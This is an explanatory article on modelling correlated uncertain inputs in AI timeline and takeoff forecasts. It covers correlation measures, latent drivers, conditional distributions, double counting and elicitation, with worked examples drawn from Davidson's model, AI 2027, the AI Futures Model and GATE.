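# Modelling correlated uncertain inputs in AI timeline and takeoff models

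## What it means for a forecast's inputs to be correlated

Researchers often use simulation models to forecast the arrival of advanced AI. A timeline model computes the year in which AI reaches a stated capability, such as performing every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Many writers call that level artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A takeoff model computes the time between one stated capability level and a higher one. Both kinds of model depend on numerical assumptions, called inputs. Nobody knows the right values for these inputs, so forecasters give each one a range and run the model many times.

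Two inputs are dependent if learning about one should change the range a forecaster gives the other. For example, if developers raise spending on AI software research quickly, they will probably raise spending on chips quickly too. A correlation is a single number that summarises this dependence. Dependence can change a forecast a good deal even when the range of every input stays the same.

### What timeline and takeoff models compute

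Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, set out the skeleton that several later models share. His simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, follows a quantity called effective compute: physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. If better algorithms let a developer train the same system with a tenth of the operations, each FLOP counts for ten. For the largest training run at any moment,

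effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

The timeline then depends on when this product reaches the amount that AGI requires. Davidson's median guess for that amount was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, more than eleven orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) above the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP of the largest run he cited.

For takeoff, Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. He called the ratio between the training requirements of those two levels the effective FLOP gap, and estimated it at about 4 orders of magnitude, with 1 to 8 plausible. Takeoff time is roughly this gap divided by the average growth rate of effective compute. The growth rate is not constant, because AI that can do part of the research speeds up the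 rest.

Other modellers use different endpoints. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) forecasts the time from an "Automated Coder", which could replace a developer's whole coding staff, to superintelligence. A takeoff speed is hard to interpret without knowing which two capability levels it covers. Whichever levels are used, a shorter time between them means a faster takeoff.

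The inputs to these forecasts are very uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), in its review of the field, notes that estimates of the brain's computing capacity, which are often used to estimate training requirements, differ by orders of magnitude depending on what is measured. A single run using best guesses would hide this uncertainty.

### Draws, marginal distributions and joint distributions

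Modellers usually handle uncertain inputs with Monte Carlo simulation. A random number generator picks one value for every input, and this set of values is called a draw. The model runs once on each draw and returns, say, an AGI year and a takeoff time. After thousands of draws, the modeller sorts the results and reads off percentiles. The research organisation Epoch AI coded Davidson's model and summarises 10,000 draws from it in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth of runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median year of full automation was 2043, but this figure is now out of date. According to the AI Futures modellers, the same model with more recent data on compute and algorithms gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

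To generate draws, the modeller must specify how the inputs vary together as well as a range for each one. The distribution of one input alone is its marginal distribution. The joint distribution describes all the inputs together, and the marginals do not determine it. Suppose that software spending and chip spending each have a 50% chance of growing fast, and that AGI arrives before some date if and only if both do. If the two are independent, both grow fast in a quarter of draws. If they always move together, both grow fast in half of draws, and if they always move in opposite directions, in none. The forecast probability of AGI by that date can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 50% with the same two marginals.

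The percentiles in a forecast table describe each output's marginal distribution, and the relation between two outputs can't be recovered from them. In the results that *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of the model's website, lists for Davidson's inputs, the median year is 2038.3 for 20% automation and 2043.3 for full automation. These medians are 5.0 years apart, but the median takeoff time in the same row is 2.9 years. Part of the discrepancy arises because the takeoff figures cover only the roughly 89% of runs that reach full automation before 2100. A more basic problem with subtracting the medians is that the modellers sorted each column separately, so the entries in a row need not come from the same run.

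Choosing the marginal distributions is often easier than deciding how the inputs depend on each other. MathWorks' *Generate Correlated Samples Using Copulas*, a software manual that is also a good short introduction, notes that a modeller can always treat the inputs as independent, but that doing so can lead to wrong conclusions. Independence is itself an assumption about the joint distribution, and it is the default when a program's author hasn't considered how the inputs are related.

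### Three measures of correlation

Pearson correlation measures how close the relation between two inputs is to a straight line. It is calculated from their covariance, which is the average, over all draws, of the product of the two inputs' differences from their means. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1 all the draws lie exactly on a rising line, and at −1 they lie exactly on a falling one. A correlation of zero means there is no linear trend, but the inputs may still have a curved relation, so they are not necessarily independent.

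To compute a Spearman correlation, the modeller replaces the smallest value of each input with 1, the next with 2 and so on, and then takes the Pearson correlation of these ranks. Kendall correlation is based on pairs of draws. A pair agrees if the draw with the higher value of one input also has the higher value of the other. The coefficient is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so a Kendall correlation of 0.5 means that three pairs in four agree. "Rank correlation" on its own usually means Spearman correlation.

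Ranks are useful when an input spans many orders of magnitude, because a Pearson correlation on the raw values can depend almost entirely on the largest draw. Suppose five draws of AGI training requirements are 10^28, 10^31, 10^34, 10^36 and 10^39 FLOP. Their mean is about 2 × 10^38, and the first four all lie below it by the same amount to within one per cent. A Pearson calculation therefore gives almost the same weight to 10^28 and 10^36, although the difference between them would move an AGI forecast by decades. Ranking the draws from 1 to 5 spaces them evenly.

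A formula that MathWorks gives puts numbers on the distortion. Take two lognormal inputs, that is, inputs whose natural logarithms are normally distributed. Let σ be the standard deviation of each logarithm and ρ the Pearson correlation between the logarithms. The Pearson correlation between the inputs themselves is then

(e^(ρσ²) − 1) / (e^(σ²) − 1).

When ρ is 0.7 and the spread is modest (σ = 0.5), the formula gives a Pearson correlation of 0.67, close to ρ. With a standard deviation of one OOM (σ = 2.3) it gives 0.20, and with two OOMs about 0.002. The correlation between the logarithms is still 0.7 in all three cases. The Spearman and Kendall correlations also stay the same, at 0.68 and 0.49, because they depend only on the order of the values, which exponentials and logarithms preserve.

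The problem is worse for negative correlations. At a standard deviation of one OOM, two inputs that move in perfect opposition (ρ = −1) have a Pearson correlation of only −0.005 between their raw values. No joint distribution of these inputs can have a Pearson correlation of −0.5. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, traced such errors to applying intuitions from the normal distribution and its relatives, where linear correlation is a natural measure, in settings where those intuitions fail.

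Modellers can also take logarithms of the inputs and then compute the Pearson correlation, which works well for lognormal inputs. Rank correlation doesn't require choosing a scale, which matters when one input is a FLOP count, another a growth rate and a third a share between 0 and 1. However, it doesn't fully determine how the inputs depend on each other. MathWorks constructs two samples that have the same marginals and rank correlation but look very different because their copulas differ. A copula is the component of a joint distribution that describes the dependence between variables.

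### Dependence in the inputs and dependence in the outputs

A simulation's results can be correlated even when its inputs are independent. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed human workforce. In his model, it does so only if two ratios both exceed one. The first is the growth of AI efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs, and the second is a measure of the growth of AI capability divided by the same quantity. Tadepalli drew the model's six inputs independently, 200,000 times, but the two ratios are still dependent because slow growth in research inputs raises both.

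The efficiency and capability ratios are correlated because they share a denominator, research-input growth, but this barely changes how often both exceed one. The efficiency ratio exceeds one in 56% of draws and the capability ratio in 85%. If they were independent, both would exceed one in about 48% of draws, and the actual figure is 49%. The effect is small because the range for research-input growth (0.64 to 1.15 in log units per year) is narrow compared with the range for efficiency growth (0.42 to 2.02).

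In Davidson's model the link between outputs is much stronger. If AGI is easy to develop, the effective FLOP gap must be small, since it cannot exceed the distance from today's training runs to AGI. Developers would also cross the gap faster, because they would reach it while still using a small fraction of the world's chips on their largest training run and could speed up by raising that fraction. Early AGI and fast takeoff therefore tend to occur in the same simulations. The equations would produce some of this pattern even if the inputs were drawn independently, but Davidson also specified correlations between inputs directly, including a medium one between training requirements and the gap.

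The AI Futures model also combines the two sources of correlation. Among its simulations that reach superhuman coding in 2027, 35% have self-improvement dynamics more aggressive than the median case of the team's earlier model, compared with 17% of all simulations. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* attributes this to parameters that strengthen automation both before and after that milestone, and to correlations the modellers specified between growth in coding ability and growth in research judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, doubts the resulting pattern. He suggests that if timelines are long, vast amounts of compute will have accumulated before AI crosses the threshold, and takeoff might then be extremely fast. If he is right, the modellers could easily lower the correlations they specified, but they would have to change the model's equations to correct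 any part of the pattern that follows from them.

Whether a model's inputs are independent depends on which quantities the modeller draws. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight parameters, all drawn independently. Two exponents govern how strongly labour and compute contribute to research. The model calculates them from two of the drawn parameters, their sum and labour's share of that sum. A larger sum raises both exponents, while a larger share raises labour's exponent and lowers compute's. With METR's ranges the second effect is bigger, so the exponents are negatively correlated even though the parameters used to calculate them are independent.

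### Distance over speed, worked through

Davidson's shorthand for takeoff is T = D / V, where T is takeoff time in years, D is the distance in OOMs of effective compute, and V is the average speed in OOMs per year. As an illustration, suppose D and V are both lognormal, with medians of 4 and 0.8, and that their natural logarithms have standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.4. The median takeoff time is then 5 years. D falls between 1.5 and 10.7 OOMs in 90% of draws, and V falls between 0.41 and 1.5 OOMs per year in 90% of draws.

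Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction: ln T = ln D − ln V. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. Hence

Var(ln T) = 0.6² + 0.4² − 2ρ(0.6)(0.4) = 0.52 − 0.48ρ.

With ρ = 0, the standard deviation of ln T is the square root of 0.52, or 0.72. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so we find the ends of the 90% interval for T by dividing and multiplying 5 years by e^(1.645 × 0.72), which is about 3.3. This gives an interval of 1.5 to 16 years. The other rows of the table repeat the calculation with ρ = −0.5 and ρ = 0.5.

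| Correlation between ln D and ln V | Median (years) | Mean (years) | 90% interval (years) | Chance of under 1 year | Chance of over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5 | 7.3 | 1.2 to 21 | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| 0 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.5 to 16 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| +0.5 | 5 | 5.8 | 2.1 to 12 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The median of T is 5 whatever the correlation, because ln T is normal and centred on ln 4 − ln 0.8 = ln 5. The mean does change with the correlation, because long takeoffs pull it up. The largest relative changes are in the tails, where a takeoff of less than a year is more than twenty times as likely in the top row as in the bottom one. The correlation would therefore matter more than most of the inputs to someone planning for a sudden takeoff, even though it has no effect on the median.

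Takeoff is very short when a draw combines a short distance with a high speed, and very long when it combines a long distance with a low speed. Negative correlation between distance and speed makes both combinations more common. Under positive correlation, long distances tend to come with high speeds, so their effects on takeoff length partly cancel.

In Davidson's account, easy AGI means a small gap and a quick crossing, so distance and speed are negatively correlated. Treating them as independent would then make the forecast too narrow. But his full model already calculates speed from other inputs, so a modeller who also added this correlation would count the same mechanism twice.

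Whether a positive correlation makes a forecast more or less certain also depends on how the model combines its inputs. Effective compute is a product, so the logarithms of its factors add, and the covariance enters the variance of the sum with a plus sign. A positive correlation, such as that between growth in software efficiency and growth in spending, therefore widens the forecast of effective compute.

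A modeller who doesn't know the correlation can still try the two extremes to see how much it could affect the forecast. In the distance-over-speed example, a correlation of −1 gives a 90% interval of 1.0 to 26 years, and +1 gives 3.6 to 6.9 years. Sandia National Laboratories published a technical review of more general bounding methods for when dependence is only partly known.

The median stays fixed in this example, but real models have ceilings and impossible combinations of inputs, which can move it. Davidson redrew parameter sets that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development, which ruled out combining a large gap with low training requirements. This lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and the median takeoff from about 5 years to about 4.

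## Deciding where a dependence belongs: equations, shared causes or sampled correlations

A modeller who thinks that two quantities rise and fall together has to decide where in the model to put that belief. There are four common options. An equation can calculate one quantity from the other. A latent driver, meaning an unobserved common cause, can move both. A conditional distribution can give one input a different range depending on the value of the other. The modeller can also leave the cause out and specify a correlation between the draws. Using two of these options for the same effect exaggerates it.

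### An equation: automation speeds up research

Takeoff models usually contain a loop in which AI systems do part of the research that improves AI systems. In the AI Futures Model, which a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, software efficiency S grows at the rate

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort.

The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Research effort depends on how good AI systems are at research, which depends on effective compute, and effective compute includes S. Suppose compute stays fixed and only "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments, improves. If taste grows in proportion to S^m, the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β), so progress speeds up if m is larger than β and slows down if m is smaller. With the median values of Eli Lifland, one of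 the model's authors, m is about 0.25 and β about 0.32, so each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings get shorter instead.

Early and late progress are correlated across these simulations because both depend on the same m and β, so the modeller doesn't have to specify a correlation. An equation is the natural choice when the modeller can describe the mechanism, especially when the effect's strength changes during the run. If AI contributes little to research at the start of a simulation and does nearly all of it at the end, no single correlation coefficient can describe both periods.

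If a dependence is written as an equation, however, a mistake in it affects every draw. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the timeline simulations behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. In these simulations, AI gradually speeds up research. In one example, the speed-up should have reached a factor of 1.87 halfway to the target, but a bug made it 3.06. The bug shifted the median forecast by about nine months.

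### A latent driver: the investment climate

Spending on training runs, spending on chip research and the hiring of AI researchers all depend on how willing investors are to fund AI. A modeller can represent this with one draw, Z, for the investment climate. After rescaling each growth rate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the modeller sets

growth rate i = λᵢZ + √(1 − λᵢ²) εᵢ,

where εᵢ is random variation specific to that input. The loading λᵢ is the correlation between the input and the climate, and the correlation between any two inputs is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.9 for training runs, 0.7 for chip research and 0.4 for hiring, the three pairwise correlations are 0.63, 0.36 and 0.28. Ten inputs would need ten loadings, whereas specifying every pair separately would take 45 correlations.

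A latent driver also makes scenarios easy to run. Setting Z to −2 represents a funding crash and lowers all three growth rates together by amounts the modeller has already chosen. Lifland and Jurkovic's original simulations had no such driver. In one, growth in compute halved from 2029 because investment could not keep rising so fast, and human-driven progress halved from about 2028 as hiring slowed. Both slowdowns happened in every draw that lasted long enough. With a latent driver, some draws would have had an early slowdown in both, and others would have had no slowdown.

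A single shared driver can't produce every pattern of dependence. For any three inputs, the product of the pairwise correlations is (λ₁λ₂λ₃)², which is never negative. Suppose chip research and hiring both rise with a company's revenue but are negatively correlated with each other because they compete for the same budget. The product of the three correlations is then negative, so the modeller needs a second driver or an equation for the budget. The loadings λ are also hard to check, because nobody observes the driver directly.

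### A conditional distribution: growth that depends on the starting point

A correlation sometimes describes the dependence between two inputs badly. This is common when one of them is categorical. The modeller can then draw the first input and use its value to select the distribution for the second.

The *AI 2027* timelines show why this can matter. They extrapolate a "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The forecast is for the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes, and Lifland's median estimate of the horizon needed for a superhuman coder was ten years of working time. In April 2025 he gave a 45% chance to exponential growth,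 in which the doubling time stays constant, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. He gave the remaining 10% to slower growth.

Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16.3 doublings. With the median doubling time of 4.5 months, exponential growth takes 73 months, before any allowance for AI speeding up research. Superexponential growth takes

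45 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) ≈ 37 months,

where 45 is 4.5 divided by 0.1. After 45 months the horizon becomes infinite, however short it was at the start. Suppose, absurdly, that today's systems had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds. Exponential growth would then take about 13 years longer, but superexponential growth would take only 8 months longer. A reader who put this value into the published code still got a most likely date in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

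Critics took this as evidence against the curve. Lifland replied, in a May 2025 update to the forecast, that the chance of superexponential growth is not independent of the starting horizon, and that anyone who greatly lowers the horizon should also lower the chance. That is a fair answer, but the original code did not link the two inputs, so a user who changed one had to know to change the other. The update replaced the fixed probability with one that rises as horizons lengthen. In the simulation that extrapolates horizons, growth is now superexponential from the outset in 25% of runs. The change made that simulation's median date five months later.

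Conditional distributions can represent almost any dependence between two inputs, but they become laborious with many inputs, because each new input may need a different range for every combination of earlier values. The modeller also cannot directly set the marginal distribution of the second input, which is an average of its conditional distributions over all the values of the first.

### A specified correlation: related difficulties

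If a modeller believes that inputs are related but has no mechanism worth modelling, specifying a correlation may be enough. Lifland and Jurkovic did this in their other timeline simulation, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins when AI reaches a top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds up the time needed to close seven remaining gaps. These include handling large codebases, working without external feedback and becoming cheap enough to run in large numbers. Lifland and Jurkovic thought the difficulties of closing these gaps were probably related, so they drew the gap sizes using a multivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7.

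Six of the gaps have lognormal distributions, while the time-horizon gap comes from a separate calculation. If the six were independent, all of them would be shorter than their medians in 1 draw in 64, or 1.6%. A correlation of 0.7 between every pair raises this to about 22%, and all six are longer than their medians equally often. Since the simulation adds the gaps together, the correlation widens the forecast at both ends. The documentation doesn't make clear whether the time-horizon gap, which has the largest median in Lifland's forecast, is part of the correlated set.

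A single latent "general difficulty" variable with a loading of √0.7 (about 0.84) on every gap gives exactly the same joint distribution, as does a chain of conditional distributions. For example, if two standard normal inputs A and B have correlation ρ, the modeller can draw A and then draw B from a normal distribution with mean ρA and variance 1 − ρ².

These descriptions stop being interchangeable when someone changes the model. Suppose a user wants to know what happens if hiring slows sharply. If the cause is a loss of investor confidence, chip spending should fall too, but if it is a new visa rule that keeps researchers out, chip spending should stay roughly the same. A correlation between hiring and chip spending fits both cases, so the user can't tell from it whether to lower chip spending as well. With a latent driver for the investment climate, the user can lower the driver in the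 first case and only the hiring input in the second.

### Double counting

Double-counting a dependence usually happens when a modeller measures how two quantities move together in the world, then imposes that correlation on the inputs of a model whose equations already produce it.

As an illustration, suppose that software progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. The model sets

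software growth = b × (growth in experiment compute)^0.5,

where b stands for everything else that affects software growth. Let the natural logarithm of compute growth have a standard deviation of 0.4 and that of b a standard deviation of 0.3. If the modeller draws the two independently, the logarithms of software growth and compute growth have a correlation of 0.55, entirely because of the equation.

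Now suppose software growth and compute growth also have a correlation of 0.55 in the modeller's historical data. The model already matches the data, but a modeller who doesn't check this may enter 0.55 as the correlation between b and compute growth. The correlation between software growth and compute growth then rises to 0.83. The 90% interval for software growth also widens, from a factor of 1.8 on either side of the median to a factor of 2.1.

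The right correlation in this example is zero, because b contains only what the equation leaves out. In general, a modeller can avoid the error by first running the model with independent inputs, measuring the correlations that result, and using sampled correlations only to add dependence that is missing. Omitting a needed correlation because "the model already has a feedback loop" is the opposite mistake, and the modeller can catch it with the same run.

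The same evidence can also enter a model twice. METR had found that time horizons doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–2025, compared with every 7 months over the whole period from 2019. Lifland and Jurkovic used the faster recent figure to shorten their estimate of the current doubling time and cited it as a reason to expect superexponential growth. Both inferences are reasonable, but they are not independent evidence for a short timeline. If the recent speed-up was temporary, the doubling time is longer and the case for superexponential growth is weaker. The two inputs are therefore dependent, but Lifland and Jurkovic described no link between them.

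### *AI 2027*: separate simulations for timelines and takeoff

Later modellers have combined these options in different ways. The table compares four simulations by the dependence that their authors describe.

| Simulation | Sampled inputs | Dependence between inputs | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, time-horizon extension (April 2025) | Required horizon, doubling time, growth pattern, cost-and-speed delay, companies' internal lead | Chance of superexponential growth depends on the horizon since May 2025; no statement about the rest | Timeline |
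| *AI 2027*, benchmarks and gaps (April 2025) | Date of top RE-Bench score, gap sizes, research speed-ups, internal lead | Correlation of 0.7 between gap sizes; no statement about the rest | Timeline |
| *AI 2027*, takeoff (April 2025) | Human-only research time for each step | No correlation in the outline of the method | Takeoff from a fixed date |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Inputs for horizons, coding, research taste and research returns, among others | Correlations between coding and research-taste inputs; sizes not in the announcement | Timeline and takeoff together |

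Lifland and Jurkovic did not state in their written forecast whether they drew the other inputs to their timelines independently, though their published code would show this. Some of the ranges are wide enough for it to matter. Lifland's 80% interval for the required horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years, and the interval for the doubling time runs from 2.5 to 9 months. The length of the exponential path is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, so a positive correlation between these inputs would lengthen both tails. All the forecasts assume that no government or company deliberately slows development.

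Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, simulated AI progress after the arrival of a superhuman coder. They assumed that the coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing. For each later milestone, they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI, and then how much AI would speed them up. For example, the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher has a 15% chance of taking no time, and otherwise would take humans a median of four years. They estimated that a superhuman coder makes this research about 5 times faster and a superhuman researcher about 25 times faster. The simulation's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

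Its authors gave each step a separate distribution. They later explained that they had derived some of the human-only times from the first one, using a parameter for diminishing returns. This connects the estimates but doesn't show that a draw with a slow first step also had slow later steps.

The takeoff forecast is conditional on a superhuman coder arriving in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that most obstacles that could block a superhuman researcher that year would also block the coder. If the coder has arrived by then, those obstacles are probably absent. This is a sensible use of a conditional distribution, but it covers only one arrival date, so a reader can't combine it with the timeline forecast to get the probability of, say, a superhuman coder in 2035 followed by superintelligence within a year.

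The timelines and takeoff forecasts don't share their draws either. The speed-up from a superhuman coder is an input to the timelines forecast, where Lifland's median is 8.5 with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 40. The summary of the takeoff forecast lists a single value of 5. If the true speed-up were 40, the coder would arrive sooner and the next step would be faster, but separate simulations can't represent this connection.

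Readers should not treat the scenario as a typical draw from either simulation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts relatively late, when changing the scenario's dates would have taken a lot of work. The forecasts therefore served mainly to explain the team's reasoning, although the takeoff forecast did inform the spacing of milestones. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, four months before the simulation's median.

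### The AI Futures Model: one simulation for both

AI Futures Project's newer *AI Futures Model* (2025) removes the break between timelines and takeoff by using the same equations for all three of its stages: AI automates coding, then research taste, and then improves itself after human researchers have become obsolete. Compute continues to grow throughout. Every draw therefore produces both a date for the Automated Coder and a time from there to superintelligence. When the team corrected an error in its published comparisons in January 2026, the superhuman coder's estimated arrival moved slightly later and takeoff became slightly slower.

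The team's main published result about the joint distribution is that early arrival and aggressive self-improvement are linked. Part of that link comes from correlations the modellers specified, which may double-count the effect of compute, depending on how they were chosen. The equations already make both coding ability and research taste rise with effective compute. If the modellers meant that AI which is unusually good at turning compute into coding ability will also be unusually good at turning it into taste, the correlation adds something new. If they relied on the two abilities having improved together in the past, the correlation counts some of the effect of compute twice, because growth in effective compute already explains part of that pattern. The announcement doesn't give the size of the correlations or state whether the remaining inputs are independent.

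A test on the public version of the model shows that its equations alone can make takeoff longer when the Automated Coder arrives later. One input sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing it from 0.90 to 1.00, which removes the superexponential trend, lengthens takeoff from 2.7 years to more than 4. The model uses time horizons only to predict when the Automated Coder arrives, so this input can affect takeoff only through the arrival date. Setting it to 0.99 delays the Automated Coder until January 2040, and takeoff then lasts four years and two months. Lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months, with the first input back at 0.90, gives almost the same arrival date and the same takeoff time. Takeoff probably takes longer because compute grows more slowly by 2040. Kokotajlo's argument for very fast late takeoffs relies instead on the stock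 of compute.

The final forecasts lose some of this joint information. Lifland thinks the model leaves out important factors, so he adjusted its results by judgement. He moved the median timeline from late 2030 to mid-2032, and raised the probability of a takeoff in under three years from 43% to 60% and in under one year from 26% to 30%. These adjustments apply to two marginal distributions, so they don't determine the joint probability. Lifland's adjusted forecasts give a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 30% chance of a takeoff in under a year, but the chance of both could be anything from 0% to 10%. It would be 3% if the two were independent. In the model, earlier arrival tends to come with faster takeoff, which suggests a higher figure, but Lifland's adjustments moved timelines later and takeoff faster.

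METR criticised how the model relies on time horizons. Changing only the input for superexponential growth could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and METR considered time horizons too poorly defined to narrow that input down. It suggested more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up developers' work. One respondent doubted that these would give much tighter estimates, but later agreed with METR's researcher that they could plausibly be the better basis by the end of 2026.

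Some of the range may also come from changing one input while holding related ones fixed. Kokotajlo found that switching to a purely exponential trend moved his own date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, but only to 2030 if he also used the more recent doubling time of about four months. He wasn't sure that the required horizon should stay the same, since a forecaster who expects exponential growth probably has a different idea of what a very long horizon means. A conditional distribution would suit his reasoning well, because the modeller could draw the growth pattern first and then draw the doubling time and required horizon from ranges that fit it.

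### GATE: dependence through the economy

Epoch AI built GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, to study how AI affects the whole economy. Investment pays for compute, compute makes AI more capable, and AI automates tasks. Automation raises economic output, which leaves more money for investment. Equations connect these quantities, which another modeller might correlate by hand, and a single run traces both the approach to full automation and the speed of the final stages.

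The documentation for GATE's online version describes users choosing parameter values and observing the result, rather than a simulation over many draws. Epoch AI presents these results as conditional forecasts, not as its own view of the future, and considers the model most useful for studying general patterns. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE reaches AGI in 2034 with median parameters. This date comes from a single set of values, so it is not directly comparable with the median of a Monte Carlo forecast. GATE's optional extension for uncertainty covers the uncertainty of investors in the simulated economy, not a forecaster's uncertainty about the model's parameters.

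If someone ran GATE on thousands of draws, correlations would belong between the parameters that stay fixed during a run, such as the training requirement for AGI and the gap between partial and full automation. There would be no need to correlate investment with compute or output, because the model calculates all three.

Epoch AI warns that GATE's solver becomes unreliable for some parameter ranges, and recommends changing the settings slightly to check whether a surprising result holds. Positive correlations would make extreme values occur together more often, which could put more draws in regions where the solver fails. Deleting those draws would change the joint distribution the modeller specified, much as Davidson's rule against implausible parameter sets did in the Full Takeoff Model.

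## Estimating the correlations and building a valid matrix

A modeller who samples two inputs as correlated has to estimate the correlation between them. The modeller can calculate it from data if both inputs were estimated from the same observations. Most pairs of inputs in a takeoff model have no such data, so the modeller has to rely on judgement. The modeller then puts the correlations in a correlation matrix, a table with one row and one column for each input, and checks that the correlations can all hold at once.

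### Inputs fitted to the same data

Many timeline models extrapolate a trend, so they need its current level and its growth rate. Modellers usually get both by fitting a line to the logarithms of past values, so the errors in the two estimates are correlated. For example, if the most recent systems happened to score above the true trend, the fitted line will end too high and rise too steeply.

For a line fitted by least squares, let d be the time between the average date of the data and today, and s the standard deviation of the dates. The correlation between the errors in today's level and in the slope is

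d / √(d² + s²).

If the data points are evenly spread over a period that ends today, the correlation between the trend's estimated current level and its slope is about 0.87, however noisy the data are. Doubling time falls as the slope rises, so its rank correlation with the level is about −0.86. A higher level and a steeper slope both make the trend reach the target sooner, so drawing them independently makes the forecast too narrow. If the forecast extends as far into the future as the data reach into the past, independent draws understate the standard deviation of the projected trend by about a quarter.

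The simplest remedy is to keep each estimate of the level with its matching slope. In a bootstrap, the modeller draws data points at random from the original set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size. The modeller then refits the line, records the level and slope as one row, and repeats the process a few thousand times. A Bayesian analysis produces a similar list, called a sample from the posterior distribution, in which parameter sets appear more often the better they fit the data and the modeller's prior beliefs. For each run of the simulation, the modeller picks a row at random and uses all its values. This needs no correlation coefficient and preserves curved relations that a coefficient would miss. The dependence is lost if the modeller summarises each column as a range and samples the ranges separately.

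A basic bootstrap treats the data points as independent, so if several are versions of one developer's model, the modeller should resample whole model families instead. The bootstrap also covers only the error from limited data. A forecaster who doubts that the trend will continue has to add that uncertainty by judgement, for example by multiplying the doubling time in each row by a random factor.

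Modellers can also calculate a correlation from the histories of two inputs, but AI histories are short. With sixteen annual observations and a measured correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.80. If the model draws one growth rate per run and holds it fixed, the modeller needs the correlation between long-run averages, which may differ from the correlation between year-to-year changes. Chip spending and hiring might both dip in a recession, for example, even if their average growth rates over twenty years are only weakly correlated.

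Some inputs, such as the returns to AI research, are parameters that nobody observes directly. Cooney and White (2023), in *Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models*, report a consensus that it is better to ask experts about observable quantities than about parameters. In their method, the modeller starts with a broad distribution for the parameters and works out what each parameter set implies for an observable quantity. The modeller then multiplies each set's probability by e^(−loss), where the loss is larger the further the implied value is from the expert's opinion.

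Applying an expert's opinion about a model's output can create correlations between the inputs that nobody specified. For example, suppose software progress equals growth in research effort multiplied by a returns parameter, and the logarithms of these two inputs start out independent and normal with the same standard deviation. If the expert's opinion about the logarithm of software progress is also normal with that standard deviation, applying it gives the logarithms of the inputs a correlation of −0.5, because a high value of one fits the opinion only if the other is fairly low. Davidson's rule of redrawing parameter sets that implied too much automation today is a crude version of the same method, with a loss of zero for permitted sets and an infinite loss for the rest.

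### Three ways to ask for a correlation

For the remaining pairs, the modeller has to ask someone for a judgement or make one alone. Clemen and Reilly (1999) described three ways of doing this in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*.

The most direct way to elicit a correlation is to ask an expert for it. An expert with statistical training can also pick the most realistic of several scatterplots, or estimate the percentage of the variance in one input that a regression on the other would explain. That percentage is the square of the Pearson correlation, so 25% means a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5.

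Another way is to ask for a probability of concordance. In Clemen and Reilly's example, the expert imagines two men chosen at random from a population. Given that one weighs less than the other, what is the probability that he is also shorter? If the answer is P, the Kendall correlation is

τ = 2P − 1.

An answer of 80% therefore means a Kendall correlation of 0.6.

The expert can also estimate one quantity after learning the other. Suppose a man's height is at the 70th percentile for his population. At what percentile would the expert expect his weight to be? Clemen and Reilly converted the answer with the formula

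expected percentile of weight = 0.5 + ρ × (percentile of height − 0.5),

where ρ is the Spearman correlation and percentiles are written as fractions. An answer of the 60th percentile gives 0.10 = ρ × 0.20, so ρ is 0.50. The answer has to lie between the 30th and 70th percentiles. Experts therefore need to understand regression toward the mean, which is the tendency for someone who is extreme in one respect to be less extreme in another.

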